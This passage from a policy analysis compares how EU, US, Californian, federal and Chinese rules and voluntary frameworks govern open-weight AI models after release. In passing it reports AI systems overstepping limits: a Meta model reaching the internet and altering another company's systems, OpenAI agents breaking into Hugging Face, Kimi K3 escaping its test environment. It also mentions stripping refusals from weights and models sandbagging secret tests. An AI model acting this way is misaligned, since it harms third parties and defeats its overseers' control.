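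The computing used to train a model is easy to measure before the model is finished, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous the model will be. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but is much better at hacking, mostly because of additional training. The Act allows exceptions to its computing threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

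### What the AI Act can do after a download

The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. OpenAI could obey such an order completely for a hosted model, but not for gpt-oss, because other people already have copies.

Someone who modifies a model can also become legally responsible for it. Tse and colleagues write that this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

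Hardly anyone who removes a safeguard would meet that test. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the heaviest retraining used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. Editing a model's weights to remove refusals can take even less. The test exempts ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but also people who publish versions without refusals. The Commission would have to rely on the general rule about systemic risk to regulate those publishers.

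Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that misuse of open models is hard to monitor, so it encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on a model. Özcan and colleagues also report that the French open-weight developer Mistral committed to the Code.

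The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, don't have to comply until August 2027.

### The American review programme

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The agency wanted the government to collect evidence on risks and benefits, evaluate it against thresholds, and be ready to limit access to weights.

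President Biden had commissioned the report in an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Its advice was not binding, but the government has broadly followed the first part. CAISI tests prominent open models after release, and officials have not restricted Chinese AI companies, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. NTIA's conclusion also depended on evidence from 2024, when open models lagged further behind in hacking.

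On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the order told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for deciding which models count as a "covered frontier model".

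Officials showed companies the framework on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days before release, a company would limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed access logs. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

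Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they might add open-weight models later. A sudden increase in an open model's abilities could prompt them to do so, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

### Should the review include open models?

The main criticism comes from Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that publishing weights is a business choice that shouldn't excuse a developer from reducing foreseeable risks. During a hacking test, a contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense for its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, to need less testing just because Meta plans to publish the weights.

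He traces the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees with them that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but thinks the government went too far in response.

One defence of the exclusion is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or training another model on its answers. This reply is weak, since the developer of a closed model can stop selling fine-tuning and close accounts. A better reply is that the reviewers could test what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and the results would be useful even if the safeguards were easy to remove.

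The exclusion is easier to defend while open models lag behind closed ones. If the government has already reviewed a closed model with the same hacking ability, it has some warning of what the next open model can do. The review would also reveal little about Chinese models if their developers declined to take part. But for hacking, that warning now comes only about four months ahead, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) predicts that the distinction will become harder to defend as open models catch up.

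The government's secrecy makes both positions hard to assess. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that outsiders don't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" will get early access. Officials could have good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer might train its model to do badly on them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that he accepted this but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. The government still hadn't published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

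### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Before releasing a model, they must publish a report on its capabilities and intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own plan, but the law doesn't require developers to get the state's permission for a release and gives the state no way to retrieve weights.

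New York and Illinois have measures similar to California's. A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would override parts of all three. The bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill.

The table shows how the main American measures would affect open-weight models.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | When it applies | Effect after download |
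|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review | Voluntary, since August 2026 | Developers of leading closed models | Up to 30 days before release | None, because it excludes open models |
| SB 53 | California law | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Before and after release | Reporting continues, but copies remain |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Development, internal use and release | Can stop the developer, but not other users |
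| Senate draft | No published text | Developers of the most advanced models | Before release | Too late to block existing copies |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Passed a House subcommittee | The Commerce Department | Mainly after release | Can still inform users about risks |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | American companies that use them | During use | Works if companies report honestly |

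The FRONTIER Act would impose more duties on larger developers. Every developer above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also need a safety plan and a yearly independent audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending above $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously.

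The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could challenge an order in court, and could face a penalty of up to $10 million for each day it disobeyed.

These orders would be much more effective against a hosted model than against downloaded weights. They apply to developers, which the bill defines as those who train a model above the threshold, so they would not cover a hospital or hosting company that only runs one. The summary also describes the orders as the only way for any federal authority to restrict such a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the final text makes an exception, that could prevent another agency from ordering hosts to stop running it.

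The bill could also miss a dangerous open model. By the formula above, GLM-5.3 would need about 430 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many as it would need to reach the EU threshold. Extra training through practice would add to its total, but the model is probably still below the bill's threshold. Federal officials could raise that threshold but apparently not lower it, whereas the European Commission can designate an individual model that is below the EU threshold.

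The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is also a problem, because it covers help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". If one open model already provided such help, a later developer might argue that its own model added nothing. The bill would then have the same weakness as safety rules that compare each new model with the last.

A draft Senate bill would apply before release, when the government can still prevent a model's weights from being published. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block models it judges unsafe. Companies could appeal to a federal court. Negotiators had not agreed how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Stan's account mentions no exemption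 for open-weight models.

Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, House members proposed a "kill switch" law that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. For an open-weight model, the government could shut down hosted services but would have to find each private copy separately.

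Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face the same liability for harm as manufacturers of faulty products, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Liability could continue after someone downloads a model because the developer still exists and can pay. It would encourage developers to be cautious before a release, but a court would have to decide how much blame belongs to someone who removed the safeguards, which Tse and colleagues consider an unsettled question.

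The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, by contrast, would promote American open models. According to Rep. Gabe Evans's office (2026), in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, the Commerce Department would identify barriers to using these models and publicly compare the models with leading ones from foreign adversaries. It would assess the foreign models' data security, accuracy, censorship, resistance to misuse and ability to help with weapons. A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September 2026.

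The comparison would help a company choose a model, because it covers cost and performance as well as risk. But the bill directs its risk assessment at foreign adversaries' models, and an American model can be just as dangerous when someone removes its safeguards. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times calls this a double standard in *GT Voice: Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. The newspaper has an obvious interest in defending Chinese models, but testing both countries' models the same way would answer its objection.

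Congress may change direction in January 2027, when Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers after the November election. Republicans hoped to pass another House AI bill before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

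### China's support for open release

China's leaders encourage open models. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted by The Wire China. He also warned about AI's advance in the same speech. The Wire China suggests that limits on open release may now be necessary, although Beijing has benefited from openness so far.

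The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in 2023. They apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, whether the model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues write that the measures mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, and deal less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

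These rules apply to the service a company offers, so they can still bind a Chinese company after it downloads an open model. They have little effect on an American who runs the same model at home, so they don't restrict most of the foreign use that worries officials in Washington.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published broader guidance on AI safety. Tse and colleagues report that it encourages model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks and their responsibilities. The guidance covers both release and later use, but it provides no way to enforce a prohibited-use clause against an anonymous user. The guidance and Z.ai's decision to delay the weights of GLM-5.3 show growing concern about open release, but neither is a government limit on publishing weights.

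### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Concordia AI and Z.ai published a voluntary framework for the most capable open-weight models in November 2026. Like the AI Act's safety duties, it applies mainly to developers before release, but it also recommends measures for model hubs, hosting companies and people who adapt models.

The framework judges risk along four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people use the model. An open model may end up in a hospital, a bank or an unsupervised personal project.
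- **Threat source** is whatever could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and unexpected behaviour by the model.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model could do after a well-resourced group had modified it.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can prevent the harm or recover from it.

A model crosses a risk threshold when the dangers from its environment, threats and capabilities exceed what society can absorb. Suppose a model could help design a dangerous pathogen. The risk would be lower if every company that makes DNA checked its orders, because the user would find the material harder to get. If the checks stopped, the same model could become too dangerous to release.

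That is more realistic than a limit based only on test scores, but the result is harder to verify. A regulator could check whether a developer had considered each dimension, but would struggle to prove that the developer's conclusion was wrong.

The framework is more definite about testing. It says developers should treat tests of maliciously fine-tuned versions as necessary before an open release, and give auditors full access to the weights. They should also retest the affected parts of a model after any major change to its data, training, tools or form of release. The framework recommends estimating early how much more dangerous a model would become without its safeguards, because the difference tends to grow with model size.

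The results help to place a model in the green, yellow or red zone, and so to decide between full release, restricted release and no release for now. If a model turns out to be red after release, the framework advises other parties to limit the harm. These are the main possibilities it mentions:

| Response | Who can act | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Check customers' identities and monitor use | Hubs, hosting companies and deployers | Control private copies |
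| Watch for modified versions and share warnings | Developers, hubs and researchers | Find versions that nobody publishes |
| Publish a safer version | The original developer | Make anyone install it |
| Improve cybersecurity and biological defences | Governments and companies | Take effect immediately |

Of the responses in the table, only better defences can protect people from a private copy of a model without anyone having to find the copy or persuade its owner to cooperate. A repaired browser, for example, resists an attack whether the attacker used the original model or a modified one.

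Z.ai publishes weights and sells hosted access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in rules that allow open releases. The framework presents Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged access, but cites only Z.ai's own launch statement. The framework doesn't state which zone the model was in or give the results of the safety tests. But it recommends stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones, which doesn't obviously benefit Z.ai.

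Tse and colleagues' list of risks leaves out loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. The red lines they borrow from a related framework include loss of control, so developers still have a reason to test for it.

Even so, the omission is hard to justify. MacCarthy cites cybersecurity researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not enter another organisation's systems. Publishing a model's weights may not make an escape more likely, but it makes the consequences harder to contain, because no single organisation can shut down every copy.

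### The Manhattan Institute's proposed trade

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, wants the government to encourage developers to publish more models. Its paper *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes an antitrust safe harbour, which would let competing AI companies cooperate on security without risking prosecution for collusion. In return, companies that used the safe harbour would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

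The companies want this protection so they can work together against theft and industrial-scale distillation. The institute wants more competition and less dependence on Chinese models. It argues that American open releases are too irregular for other companies to plan around. Of the models it counted above 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese ones had Apache or MIT licences, compared with 29% of the American ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, similarly wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

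American models could be safer for the businesses that use them. The institute cites a 2025 CAISI test in which agents running on DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents running on the American models used for comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss was at least as resistant to hijacking as every DeepSeek model, so a developer can publish weights without losing this protection.

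The same argument doesn't apply to deliberate misuse. The institute also cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. Someone who has an American model's weights can remove its refusals, so the 8% is a poor guide to how a criminal's modified copy would respond. The independent evaluators would need to test modified versions as well.

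Timing the releases would also be difficult. The institute acknowledges that the released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so valuable that releasing them would harm their developers. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind, a company that published its year-old models would attract few users. If it published newer ones, it would give up more of its advantage and leave defenders less time to prepare.

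A release schedule could put pressure on evaluators too. If a company had promised a release in March and evaluators found signs in February that the model was dangerous, the company could lose its antitrust protection by delaying. Evaluators would need the power to postpone the release without the company losing its protection. They would also need to distinguish honest delays from attempts to keep the protection without releasing anything.

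Congress might also offer companies antitrust protection without requiring open releases. A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee contains an AI-related antitrust exemption, except for companies that the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission found to be acting in bad faith. Few companies would accept the institute's trade if they could get a similar exemption on easier terms.

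The proposal is more promising for moderately capable models that businesses want than for models close to a dangerous threshold. It would bind only companies that chose to use the safe harbour, and nearly all of its safety value would come from the evaluation before release. Ending a company's antitrust protection after a bad release might discourage another, but it wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

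### Rules for hubs, hosts and users

MacCarthy would make the government's review mandatory and ban open models that fail it. He would enforce the ban by extending it to hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In response to the objection that only law-abiding companies would obey, he points out that governments enforce gun control and laws against child abuse images even though some people break them.

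The comparison supports trying to reduce access, though it doesn't show how much a ban would achieve. A ban enforced through hosts would work best for very large models such as Kimi K3 and would be much less effective for models that fit on a laptop. A Chinese host or a hub such as Alibaba's ModelScope might also ignore an American ban.

Hubs would need more than a list of banned files, because a search for identical copies would miss modified ones. They could compare the weights of suspicious uploads with those of a banned model, but checking every large upload would be expensive. A law could reasonably require hubs to act on reports and examine popular copies first.

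Identity checks on customers would be more practical for hosting companies than for hubs, because hosting companies already have billing records and ongoing contact with each customer. Strict checks would burden students and researchers who want harmless models, which is a reason to limit the checks to the most dangerous models.

Rules for users can work without controlling who has a model's weights. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, for example, apply to a company that uses AI to assess job applicants, whether it rents a closed model or runs an open one. If an applicant complains, a regulator can investigate the company. Such rules work much less well against an anonymous attacker, who has no public business to inspect and is already breaking the law.

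The Trump administration is considering a lighter rule for businesses. NDTV reports that companies that use Chinese models, as Airbnb does for customer service, might have to say so on their websites. This would help customers and investigators learn where the models are used, while letting businesses keep using them. But it would cover only companies that admit to using the models, and a label based on nationality wouldn't tell customers whether a particular copy was safe. A more useful notice would name the exact model, its version and any major changes.

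Licences can also impose conditions on users, but developers have trouble enforcing them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese organisations used Meta's Llama for military purposes, which its licence prohibited. Meta could sue an identifiable company in a country where the courts would hear the case, but it would have little chance of stopping a foreign army.

MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China to address the limits of national law, beginning with narrow technical dangers such as hacking and biological attacks. He would also make access to the American market conditional on safety tests for all models, open or closed. This would give Z.ai and Moonshot a reason to cooperate, since both sell hosted services. It would have less influence over a developer that posted its weights online and earned nothing from American customers.
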